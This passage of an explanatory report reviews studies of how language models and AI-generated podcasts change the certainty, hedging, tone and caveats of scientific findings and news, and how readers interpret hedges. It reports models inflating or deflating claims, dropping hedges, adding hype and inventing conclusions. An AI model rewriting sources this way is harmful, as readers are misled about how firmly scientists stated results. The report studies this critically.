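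Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already firm. In one case, the source reported that three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach an industry code. Claude wrote that they had "identified" the advertisements as violating it, which implies that the participants were right.

Models can also deflate a claim, making it sound less certain than it did in the original. One paper stated that an increase in crop yields "is therefore shown to be more effective" at reducing land use when combined with other measures, and a model changed this to "The results suggest". The change misreports how firmly the scientists stated their result, even if a cautious editor might approve of it.

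### Larger models

Most of the five models in the first test are small. Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The figures are percentages of all rewrites.

| Model | News: any change | News: surer | News: less sure | Radiology paraphrase: surer | Radiology paraphrase: less sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
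| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

The larger Claude models changed certainty less often in news, entirely because they inflated it less often. All three deflated about a quarter of the findings. Gemini 3.5 Flash deflated less than the smaller Gemini model but inflated just as often, so its errors were more one-sided.

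GPT-5.4, the largest GPT model in the test, is an exception to the general pattern. It changed certainty in 46.1% of its news rewrites, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 nano, but it made only 15.1% of the rewrites more certain and twice as many less certain. On radiology, it made text more certain almost six times as often as less certain, so it doesn't generally make text more cautious.

The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, belongs to the same family, and models sometimes favour their own style. But GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty in news more often than it raised it when measured with the classifier (16.4% against 10.8%), which gives some reassurance about the direction.

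Liao and colleagues found a similar difference between developers when they asked models to revise paragraphs to hold up under peer review. GPT-5.4 weakened or narrowed 20% of the authors' claims and GPT-6-astra 38%, compared with 8% to 17% for four models from other developers. The two results suggest a tendency in recent GPT models, but they may not have the same cause, because mentioning peer review invites caution in a way that asking for a newspaper sentence does not.

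The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models in the table are usually also newer. The three Claude models have different version numbers, as do the two Gemini models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which could behave differently. Distortion is unlikely to be a fault of only small, cheap models, since each of the eight models changed certainty in at least 39.5% of its news rewrites.

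### Whole abstracts and reports

Because people rarely ask a model to convert a single sentence, Belem and colleagues also used 500 abstracts from papers published in 2020, 100 from each of five fields in the life and social sciences, and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The models paraphrased both kinds of text. They also summarised each abstract in one sentence and simplified each report for patients. The judge then compared the claims or sentences that appeared in both the original and the rewritten text.

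| Model | Abstracts: claims changed | Abstracts: inflated per deflated | Reports: sentences changed | Reports: inflated per deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0% | 3.1 | 2.0% | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 11.3 | 3.4% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8% | 10.8 | 4.1% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 6.3 | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8% | 3.6 | 4.5% | 0.9 |

These rates are lower than those for single sentences, but they apply to each claim, and a document contains several. The X-ray reports from which the researchers drew their single sentences average about six sentences each. If Claude Haiku changes 3.4% of sentences, and the changes are independent, about one report in five of that length would contain at least one changed sentence. The rate for reports is low partly because most of their sentences are flat descriptions, such as a statement that the lungs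 are clear, which give a model little to distort.

The models leaned much more toward inflation with abstracts than with single findings. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama, which were roughly balanced on single findings, inflated abstracts more than three times as often as they deflated them, and Claude Haiku inflated them 11 times as often as it deflated them. This is possibly because a model condensing a whole abstract into one sentence has less room for qualifications, but the published figures pool the summaries with the paraphrases, so they can't confirm this. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence.

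### Five paraphrases in a row

Text on the internet often passes through several rewrites. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in total. The judge compared every version with the original sentence.

For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round, and the rates then levelled off. For radiology, inflation kept growing. Claude Haiku's paraphrases expressed more certainty than the original in 20% of cases after one round and in 40% after five. Across the models, inflation rose by 13 to 20 percentage points from the first round to the fifth. Deflation hardly changed, and it stayed under 15% for every model except Llama.

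The radiology sentences changed in small steps, as in this chain about fluid around the lungs:

1. The radiologist wrote that there "could be" tiny effusions.
2. A later version said that they "may be present".
3. A version after that said that they "are present".

An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might accept the first change, and could not know that the last version had started from "could be". Once a version sounded more certain than the original, later versions rarely went back, while versions that sounded less certain often ended up sounding more certain.

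The radiology sentences had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. This fits the pattern, but the two sets differ in many other ways, and Belem and colleagues do not treat the difference in hedging as proof of the cause.

Doubt does not seem to build up in the same way when a model only polishes a text. Liao and colleagues had GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 polish computer-science paragraphs for three rounds. After the third, the models had retracted only 0.2% of the original claims and added almost no unsupported qualifications. These measures can't detect inflated claims, so the result doesn't show that polishing is harmless.

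### Comparisons with human writers

The scientific findings came with sentences from real news stories about the same results. Belem and colleagues ran their judge on these as well and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the five models' news versions. The comparison is not controlled, as the researchers say, so it does not show that models distort certainty two or three times as often as journalists.

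The selection of the pairs probably favours the journalists. Belem and colleagues kept only findings whose news sentence earlier annotators had rated as a close match. This excluded news sentences that had changed a finding too much, but the models' rewrites were not filtered in this way. The journalists could also put a caveat elsewhere in the article, whereas the models had to fit everything into one sentence. The researchers give only the total for the human sentences, so it is unclear whether journalists inflated more often than they deflated.

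A fair test would give people and models the same text and instructions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues came closer to this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), although they studied revision rather than a change of audience. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

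The students made small changes that went in different directions, while the models made larger ones that left their versions more alike. In a general revision, the models increased the density of positive words by 37% to 54% and of negative words by 24% to 38%. The students typically changed either by less than 5%. In the terms of the coffee example, this is closer to added enthusiasm than to higher certainty.

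Abdulhai and colleagues did not count hedges in their main analysis, but one of their examples shows a model removing one. A student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, dropped "perhaps". It also wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion.

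The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions. Writers often hedge in the first person, with phrases such as "I think" or "we believe", so cutting pronouns can also remove hedges. For example, rewriting "we believe that the tax failed" as "the tax failed" removes both. The pronoun counts don't show how often this happened.

In a second experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. The 27 who relied on it heavily were 68.9% more likely to produce a neutral essay than people without a chatbot. A neutral essay can still contain very confident sentences ("money clearly matters, and so does friendship"), so this result doesn't rule out inflation. Commitment to a position and certainty about a claim need separate measures.

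In the second experiment, the researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but the participants decided how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more likely to let the chatbot write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. The experiment with the 86 drafts avoids this problem because the models and the students started from the same texts.

### Hedges in published abstracts

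If models remove hedges in experiments, and researchers now use models to write papers, hedges might also be disappearing from published papers. *SciZoom* covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measures how often ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", appear in abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their rate fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%.

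The change is small in absolute terms. These abstracts average 177 words, so the listed hedges fell from about one per three abstracts to one per four. The decline also appears within NeurIPS (31.1%) and ICLR (20.7%), the two conferences with papers from both periods, so a change in the mix of conferences doesn't explain it.

Comparing two periods cannot show that models caused the fall, because hedging may already have been declining. Going by the conference years, the later papers are on average about two and a half years newer than the earlier ones. If the rate had been falling by 10% a year since 2020, with no change when ChatGPT appeared, the two averages would differ by about as much as they do. A steady fall of 5% a year would account for about half the difference. The Cardiff group's comparison of press releases from 2014 and 2015 had the same weakness.

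Machine-learning researchers also moved to new topics over the same period, and a paper that reports benchmark scores may need fewer hedges than one that proposes an explanation. *SciZoom* leaves adjustments for topic and length to future work. Its short list of hedges also omits words such as "perhaps".

One argument for blaming models for the decline in hedges is weak. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed at about 9.3 per 1,000 words as hedges declined. *SciZoom* argues that a change in research norms should have made these words more common, so the selective loss of hedges points to models. But norms could change so that authors hedge less without boasting more. Heavy use of models might also be expected to raise the count of assertive words, since models often replaced cautious verbs with stronger ones in Belem and colleagues' experiments.

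Better evidence would come from yearly counts that start well before 2022. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction and includes a list of 57 hedges. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) uses an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in a feature before the models arrived and tests whether it changed afterwards. The use of "moreover" fell relative to its earlier trend in all four fields shown, but by much more in AI papers than in medical preprints. A similar test for hedges would separate an old decline from a new one, but it couldn't rule out the effects of other changes that began around the same time, such as the rush of papers about language models.

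Rewriting old abstracts avoids the problem of dates, because any difference between the two versions must come from the rewriting. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba to rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. The study tests software that detects such rewrites. Its main results don't show how many hedges the models removed, but counting the hedges in the same pairs of abstracts would.

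The procedure was more likely to remove hedges than most authors' use of a chatbot, though, because each model first reduced the abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list. A hedge left out of the list had little chance of returning. The model versions also wrote very differently from each other. A detector trained to recognise GPT-4's rewrites caught only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. The papers that *SciZoom* counts as later cover three years of such versions and include work by authors who used no model, so a single average can't show how much each version or group of authors contributed to the fall.

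## Evaluations of AI-made podcasts, dialogues, videos and posts

A model has little room for caveats when it must fit a study into one news sentence. But the script of a 15-minute podcast is many times longer than an abstract, so lack of space is a poor explanation if the script omits caveats.

Most of the evidence concerns Audio Overviews, a feature Google added in September 2024 to NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about documents that the user uploads. An Audio Overview is a recording of two synthetic podcast hosts chatting about those documents. Rettberg (2026), in *AI-generated podcasts*, mentions a company that a year later was producing 3,000 AI-generated episodes a week for about a dollar each. In WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* (2025), a researcher describes an email from Academia.edu, a commercial site for sharing research, announcing that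 it had made a podcast about the researcher's article on law professors' citations without being asked.

### How a document becomes a conversation

In Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, Parsa Hejabi, a doctoral student in computer science, describes the usual steps and what can go wrong in each. The table applies these steps to the invented coffee study, and the examples in its last column are also invented.

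| Step | Possible damage | Coffee example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the main information | Some of it goes missing | The program keeps "fewer falls" but misses "the design cannot show cause" |
| Choose the most important threads | One detail or viewpoint gets too much weight | The finding gets six minutes and the caveat five seconds |
| Write the script | The model invents links between facts, or irrelevant metaphors | A host explains that caffeine keeps older people alert |
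| Generate the voices | The delivery adds emotion | A host gasps at "fewer falls" |

Hejabi was talking about such systems in general, and a particular product may combine some of these steps. He also warned that attribution can disappear when a program compresses a text. A summary box on the same web page omits the "can" in its heading for this point, "Attribution disappears in conversion".

Having two speakers creates a further risk, because they can reinforce each other's mistakes. The hosts in Rettberg's transcripts constantly interject "right", "yeah" and "exactly". In a podcast about the board papers of a Norwegian university, one host described student fees as the biggest part of its income. The other concluded that the university was "pretty reliant on those tuition dollars", and the first replied, "They are." Public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get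 most of their income from the government. In the invented coffee podcast, the same kind of agreement makes an initially accurate report inaccurate.

Listeners are also less able than readers to catch such an error. Stadler, Richters and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles*, point out that audio plays at a fixed pace and that listeners may not have the paper's figures or references in front of them.

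### Ratings by authors and specialists

Philip Moons of the University of Leuven and his colleagues asked researchers to judge podcasts about their own papers. A June press release (European Society of Cardiology, 2025) announced the results. The ten papers came from the *European Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing*, which Moons edits. Five reported original research, and the others included two reviews and a patient's perspective, according to Optics and Photonics News' *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication*. Moons's team asked NotebookLM only for a "deep-dive conversation". They kept eight podcasts unchanged and remade two, with a time limit or a tighter focus on nurses. Each author listened to a podcast lasting five to 17 minutes, filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview three days later. Nobody had told the authors that the hosts were synthetic.

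Most authors considered the podcasts reliable and liked how simply they explained the research. But some objected to hype, including the words "amazing", "groundbreaking" and "totally". They also noticed missing context and misused medical terms, and one podcast confused the management of heart failure with its diagnosis. The press release does not give the number of authors who complained about hype, so it is unclear how common the hype was.

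Ian Flynn of the University of Pittsburgh and Sean Peters of Middlebury College tested NotebookLM on three papers about volcanism on Mars: a five-page letter, a 29-page research paper and a 23-page review. They found the podcasts engaging and the analogies creative and fairly accurate, according to Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher*. Every podcast also contained errors, always towards the end. In one, the hosts went from the identification of a volcanic feature to liquid water and the possibility of life on Mars, though the paper had drawn neither conclusion.

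This error differs from a lost hedge because the paper contained no cautious sentence about life on Mars for the model to strengthen. Other errors in the three podcasts were subtler, and Flynn and Peters thought non-experts might not notice them.

The position of the errors may be related to how these podcasts end. Rettberg found that the hosts usually finish by asking listeners what they think or encouraging them to stay curious. In a podcast about a Martian volcano, water and life could easily come up as a thought-provoking ending. This is a guess, and three podcasts are too few to test it, but the last few minutes of such podcasts are worth checking.

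In a 2025 study in *Radiology*, Tejani and colleagues analysed the content and quality of AI-generated podcast summaries of radiology articles. The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiology Podcast* devoted an episode to the study, comparing the speed and convenience of such summaries with their accuracy and nuance.

Some evaluations hardly test faithfulness. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues (2026) had six physicians rate two Japanese podcasts made from papers on medical teaching. The seven items on the rating scale included background information, sound quality and structure, references, usefulness and how engaging the podcast was, but none covered whether the podcast matched the paper. All six physicians gave both podcasts two or three points out of three for being interesting, a score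 that an excitable host could only raise. In the free comments, specialists in medical education warned that the content might seem "somewhat oversimplified" to listeners who knew the field.

### Accurate but incomplete

In *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from the largest group of raters, 230 pharmacy students who had just studied and presented a randomised trial on urinary tract infections. Each student then listened to a short NotebookLM podcast about the trial and commented on whether the podcast was accurate, whether anything in it was misleading and whether it left out anything important.

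Of these students, 73% called the podcast accurate and 4% called it inaccurate. But 32% of those who addressed the question found it misleading, and 77% thought it omitted something important. Similarly, Heston found that most news reports written by people stated a trial's conclusion correctly but mentioned none of its limitations.

The 77% is weak evidence about caveats in particular. Any short podcast has to leave out most of a paper, and asking students whether it neglected anything important encourages them to name something. The published percentages don't separate missing limitations from other omissions, such as a missing dose. The students were also beginners, and nobody checked whether their criticisms were right.

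Twenty percent of students found the podcast about a food supplement trial misleading, compared with 37% for a comparison of antibiotics and 48% for a trial that compared anti-inflammatory painkillers with antibiotics. The last was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is worse than another by more than a set margin. Conclusions from such trials are easy to distort, because "not much worse" can become "just as good" in conversation. However, different students rated each podcast, and Shoulders and colleagues say they can't determine why the results differed.

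### Journalists who heard their own stories

In summer 2026 Straight Arrow asked four journalists to judge NotebookLM podcasts about their own articles. News stories are useful for this test because their writers have usually tried to keep the tone neutral.

Three of the four heard a change in tone or viewpoint. Gabriela Flores had written about the New York mayor's approach to two infrastructure projects. The podcast concentrated on one of them and, she said, "sort of took the perspective of the protesters". It also suggested motives for the mayor's choice that weren't in her article, such as wanting a quick fix. Miranda Dunlap's story about a flooded neighbourhood mentioned homeowners who had paid for their own repairs. The hosts digressed from this to call disaster insurance a scam, and expressed shock throughout the 18-minute podcast. A reporter at 404 Media found that a podcast about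 AI-generated pornography of a Vatican mascot ridiculed the church, which his article had not done.

These changes affect tone and viewpoint more than certainty, although the invented motives are also unsupported claims. The insurance example shows how changes in tone and certainty can occur together, because the host's shocked tone required a stronger claim than the article's modest detail about repair bills.

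Jessica Craig, an epidemiologist and Straight Arrow's health reporter, had a much better experience. She deliberately chose a nuanced article she had written about how parents decide whether to vaccinate their children. She thought the podcast covered every viewpoint in it without oversimplifying or pushing listeners towards a conclusion. She also liked a metaphor the model had added to explain the science, in which the immune system is a sleepy security guard and vaccines contain a siren that wakes the guard.

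Craig's result is the best evidence that a podcast can preserve nuance, but it may not apply to a typical research paper. Her article was about the range of views, so a program that summarizes the main points would naturally include that range. In an abstract, "may" is one word in a sentence about something else, and a program can keep the finding but drop the hedge. A podcast about a single uncertain result would be a fairer test of hedging.

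### Excitement about a blank page

Rettberg, a media scholar, studied the hosts' style by giving NotebookLM texts very unlike American podcasts. The texts included the Norwegian board papers, a Norwegian joke, a blog post in African American Vernacular English and a chemistry textbook from 1817. Rettberg also uploaded a blank one-page PDF and generated 20 podcasts from it.

NotebookLM's hosts called Jane Marcet's textbook *Conversations on Chemistry* "mind blowing". Rettberg observes that they treated every piece of information as equally exciting and never objected to anything in their source. The textbook is also a dialogue, but when a pupil says that all bodies consist of fire, air, earth and water, her teacher tells her to forget this idea. Two speakers therefore don't have to reinforce each other's mistakes. If one of NotebookLM's hosts corrected the other, as Marcet's teacher does,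 the format could help to preserve caveats.

The podcasts generated from a blank page are even more informative, because any enthusiasm in them must have come from the system. In one, the hosts read out what appear to be instructions for writing the script, including a request for a detail "that the listener will find memorable or surprising". In another, a host quoted a sentence the model had invented, about a conduit that "must remain obscured", and added, "Chills, right?" The request for a surprising detail may explain some of the hype in podcasts about real papers, since a model instructed to surprise the listener may choose the most striking result and present it as striking, even if the paper does not.

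The system can also add caveats of its own, so a caveat in a podcast does not prove that the model preserved one from the source. In the podcast that exposed the instructions, a host reminded listeners that the document offered "one particular perspective", although it contained no perspective.

Rettberg also notes that the hosts often sound unsure, with phrases such as "I think they might be, you know". This doesn't contradict the complaints about hype, since enthusiasm and certainty can change separately. But it makes counting hedges an unreliable way to measure whether a podcast keeps a paper's uncertainty, because the hosts' chatty manner could produce a high count even if every hedge from the paper had disappeared.

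Rettberg interpreted the transcripts without counting such phrases, and none of the source texts was a modern research paper. All the podcasts used the "Deep Dive" style, which was originally the only one and is still the default. The styles Google has added since may sound different.

### Scoring scripts turn by turn

Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, evaluated podcast scripts on a much larger scale. They collected 1,500 documents, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources, and had five models turn them into conversations between a host who asks questions and an expert who answers. They tested only the text of the scripts and did not use NotebookLM to write them.

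A model judge, GPT-4o, scored each turn from 1 (entirely unfaithful) to 5 (faithful), according to how well the document supported it. A script's score is the average over its turns:

*f* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ) ÷ *m*

Here *r* is the score of a single turn and *m* is the number of turns. The judge also scored each whole script from 1 to 5 for coverage, meaning how much of the document's important content the script included.

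| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.89 | 4.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.75 | 3.97 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | similar to Qwen2.5 32B | 4.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | similar to Qwen2.5 32B | 2.75 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | about 3.5 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o did best when it was the judge, but it also beat Qwen2.5 72B when Qwen was the judge. Differences between fields were larger than those between models. Averaged over the models, faithfulness scores were lowest for academic papers (3.38) and highest for policy documents (4.05). Medical journal articles were a separate group and scored in between, so the 3.38 does not cover all research.

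Dutta and colleagues suspect that scores vary because models know more about some fields than others and add that knowledge to the script. In their example, NotebookLM's podcast about a 2017 paper on language models mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The statement is true but counts as unfaithful because ChatGPT did not exist in 2017. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a script misled anyone.

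The judge's scores agree reasonably well with human ratings. Ten annotators rated 328 turns from 30 scripts. Their agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69, and their ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.63. Belem and colleagues' annotators, who compared certainty, had an agreement of only about 0.25.

None of these scores measures how many hedges the models lost. The judge might lower the score of a turn that changes "may prevent" to "prevents", but the study doesn't count such changes separately from invented facts. The annotated scripts had about 11 turns each, so a script with one entirely unfaithful turn and ten perfect ones would still average 4.6.

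Omitted caveats are even harder to detect with this method. If the expert correctly reports that coffee drinkers fell less often, the turn deserves a high faithfulness score, even if neither speaker mentions that the study can't show cause. Llama's scripts were about as faithful as those of Qwen2.5 72B but left out far more of the documents, so a script's faithfulness score is a poor guide to its coverage. The coverage score might reflect a missing caveat, but only if the judge considered that caveat a major point.

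All five models date from 2024, so current models could do better or worse. Dutta and colleagues also developed a method to detect and rewrite unfaithful turns. It raised the scores, but it wasn't designed for hedges either.

### Short videos and social posts

For *Google’s new AI converts news stories to TikTok videos*, Straight Arrow also asked journalists about short videos that a Google tool made from their articles. One video, based on a story about New York's treatment of incarcerated people, shows an ominous stack of papers, a grey hallway leading to a barred window, and later a dingy room with a tattered sheet over a hospital bed. Kennedy Sessions, the story's lead reporter, called the effect "spooky, and kind of scary".

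Pictures like these can change the tone of a story. They could suggest something worse than the reporter found, even if the narrator read every hedge aloud. The methods described so far for measuring certainty would not detect this, because they all compare texts. One journalist's impression of one video is enough to show that checking the narration isn't sufficient, though it can't show how often this happens.

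No published test appears to systematically compare the social posts and threads that models write about research with the papers they describe. The closest evidence comes from similar genres. Wührl and colleagues found that people's tweets often broadened a paper's claim, and Belem and colleagues found frequent changes in certainty when models wrote one-sentence news versions. Models are unlikely to avoid both problems in posts, which are just as short and have to compete for attention. But a thread has room for a caveat in its second or third post, and a user can ask for a sober tone, so the rates for tweets and news may not hold for model-written posts. Wührl and colleagues' collection would be a good starting point for a test because it already contains human tweets about known findings, which researchers could compare with posts by models.

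### How much the ratings reveal about enthusiasm

Listeners with little in common have complained that NotebookLM's hosts exaggerate. Besides the nursing researchers and Dunlap, the maker of a hydrology app writes in *AI-generated podcast about the Global Watersheds App* that the hosts overstate the significance of technical papers, calling everything a "big deal" and a "game changer". Together with Rettberg's blank page, even these few reports are enough to establish that the system sometimes adds enthusiasm that isn't in the source.

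Flynn and Peters found errors in all three NotebookLM podcasts they checked, but this result is compatible with a wide range of error rates. If only half of all NotebookLM podcasts contained errors, three chosen at random would still all contain errors one time in eight. The study by Moons and his colleagues doesn't narrow the range much, because it covered only ten nursing papers and they replaced two of the original podcasts before anyone rated them.

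Authors are good at noticing false statements about their own work, but they may be poor at noticing a missing caveat, because they know their study's limits well and can fill them in from memory as they listen. They also benefit when a host calls their research groundbreaking, and the Cardiff group found that scientists usually approve the press releases that exaggerate their results. So when an author calls a podcast reliable, that is only weak evidence that it kept the paper's hedges, while a complaint about too much praise is more convincing.

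Part of that complaint may be about style. The press release mentions the hype together with the hosts' American accents, and the authors were an international group. Some listeners may hear "amazing" as ordinary friendliness, and others as a judgement of the study's importance. A trustworthiness rating doesn't distinguish these reactions, and neither reaction shows whether the podcast made the finding sound more certain.

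The author study also had no human podcasts about the same papers for comparison. Shoulders and colleagues cite an evaluation in which health educators judged AI-generated podcasts comparable to human ones, but both kinds could contain the same amount of hype. People also use hype, as in the press release about the nursing podcasts, where Moons recalls being "flabbergasted" by his first test and says that AI podcasts "could really be a game-changer".

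## What readers make of hedges and of their absence

The authors and journalists who rated podcasts about their own work already knew the source text, but most listeners and readers have only the converted version. A lost hedge matters to them if it changes what they believe. Researchers have tested this with headlines, caveats and chatbot answers, but apparently not yet with findings that a model has converted from one genre to another.

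### Causal phrases that readers tell apart

*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how far one thing caused another. *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) describes the first, in which 71 people scored headlines about science, politics and sport out of 100. Headlines such as "Being breast fed makes children behave better" scored 75 or more, while versions with "is linked to" or "is associated with" scored around 50. Readers' level of science education made no difference.

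Further experiments added "can", "may", "might" and "could". Overall, readers distinguished three groups of wordings.

| How causal it sounds | Wordings |
|---|---|
| Most | "makes", "increases" |
| Less | "can make", "can increase" |
| Least | "may", "might" or "could" cause, "linked to", "associated with" |

They did not consistently rank the wordings in the bottom row. Adams and colleagues later coded the headlines in their press-release trial using the same distinctions.

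Deleting "may" from "coffee may prevent falls" therefore moves the claim from the bottom row to the top, a change that readers notice. Changing "is associated with fewer falls" to "may prevent falls" leaves the claim in the bottom row, so the invented explainer, in which coffee "may keep older people steady", might give readers much the same impression as the abstract.

A score of 50 is hard to interpret, though. A reader might choose it to express uncertainty, meaning there is an even chance that breastfeeding has any effect, or to indicate that the effect is modest.

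Readers can infer a cause from a statement that reports only an association. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) used nonsense names to rule out prior knowledge. Participants read statements such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben" and chose which of the two caused the other. Across versions that described higher or lower risk or probability, 82% to 94% of answers identified the first item as the cause.

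Participants had to choose a direction, so their answers show which one people prefer but not whether they would have thought of a cause themselves. In a follow-up, 100 participants could also answer that a third factor explained both. For statements about risk or probability, most still chose the first thing as the cause. When the statement was only "X is associated with Y", 47% chose one of the two causal answers.

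The phrase "a possible association between coffee and a lower risk of falling", from the abstract in the coffee example, is close to the wording that people read as causal. A conversion could copy it exactly and still leave many readers thinking that coffee prevents falls. The abstract's last clause, that the design cannot show cause, therefore probably helps readers more than the word "association", although Gershman and Ullman did not test caveats.

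### What a caveat changes

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested how readers respond to caveats. They shortened nine press releases and presented them as news stories, one of which reported that extra testosterone reduces empathy. Each story had no caveat, a general one saying that more research was needed, or a specific one that added a reason, such as the simplicity of the task.

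Of the first 164 participants, 83 rated the researchers' confidence from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered their ratings by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. The other 81 rated how interesting the stories were, and caveats made no difference. In a separate group of 99, caveats didn't make the stories seem harder to understand.

Bott and colleagues then introduced an irrelevant remark about activity in a brain region with the words "One caveat to the findings". Perceived confidence fell by about 6 points, although the remark did not limit the findings. The same kind of remark had no such effect when the story presented it as exciting news.

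Readers therefore respond partly to the label. This helps a writer whose caveat is too technical for most people, but it also means a model could make a solid finding sound doubtful by adding a stock sentence about further research. With a specific caveat, readers at least know what is in doubt.

These experiments measured how sure participants thought the researchers were, not what participants themselves believed. A participant can notice that the scientists are cautious and still conclude that testosterone makes people less empathetic. Participants also read the caveat immediately before the question, whereas a newspaper may print it many paragraphs below a bold headline.

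Research on corrections suggests that a late caveat may not undo a first impression. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then read that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause.

### Credibility of scientists and journalists

Writers may also drop hedges because they fear that doubt makes scientists look less competent. In *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) gave 910 undergraduates news articles about cancer research that differed in how much uncertainty they contained and who expressed it. Readers found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when an article contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who did the research. Attributing it to outside scientists did not have the same benefit.

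The amount of uncertainty had little effect on how much readers learned. More uncertainty may have helped readers with little anxiety about cancer answer questions correctly and hindered those with a lot, but this effect was only marginally significant.

In a later experiment with four news stories and 1,082 participants, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues found that people were less fatalistic after reading hedged stories (*Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*). Other experiments on trust have had mixed results, and some found no difference between hedged and unhedged news. It is therefore uncertain whether hedging increases trust, but these results give writers little reason to expect a large penalty for it.

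Jensen's result suggests that a conversion should also preserve who expressed a doubt. Attributing a warning to the researchers, as in "The researchers warn that their study cannot show cause", may earn them more trust than having a podcast host give the warning, because the host could sound like an outsider criticising the study. Nobody has tested this with synthetic hosts.

### Generics read by laypeople, scientists and models

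Peters and colleagues compared how different groups interpret generics in a study published in *Public Understanding of Science* in April 2026. They analysed answers from 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts, who had a postgraduate or professional one. Most of the experts worked in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

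Each participant rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers in psychology and medicine. Six were generics, six were in the past tense and six were hedged, and the form of each conclusion varied between participants. Participants used five-point scales to rate how many people each finding applied to, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

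The table shows how ratings of the generic statements differed from those of laypeople, in points.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility | Likelihood of using or sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Peters and colleagues had predicted that the models would give lower ratings than laypeople. The 39 experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

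A psychologist who writes "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages listeners' self-disclosure" may therefore mean something narrower than a lay reader understands. The study doesn't show which of them is right, because nobody established how far the 18 findings generalise. The laypeople in the study were well educated, so the gap could be larger in the general public.

The ratings show that both models consistently associate generics with broad and credible findings, but they are not beliefs, and 50 chats with one model are not comparable to 50 different people. The association fits the earlier evidence that models often write generics in summaries, though a high rating for a sentence does not show that a model would write it.

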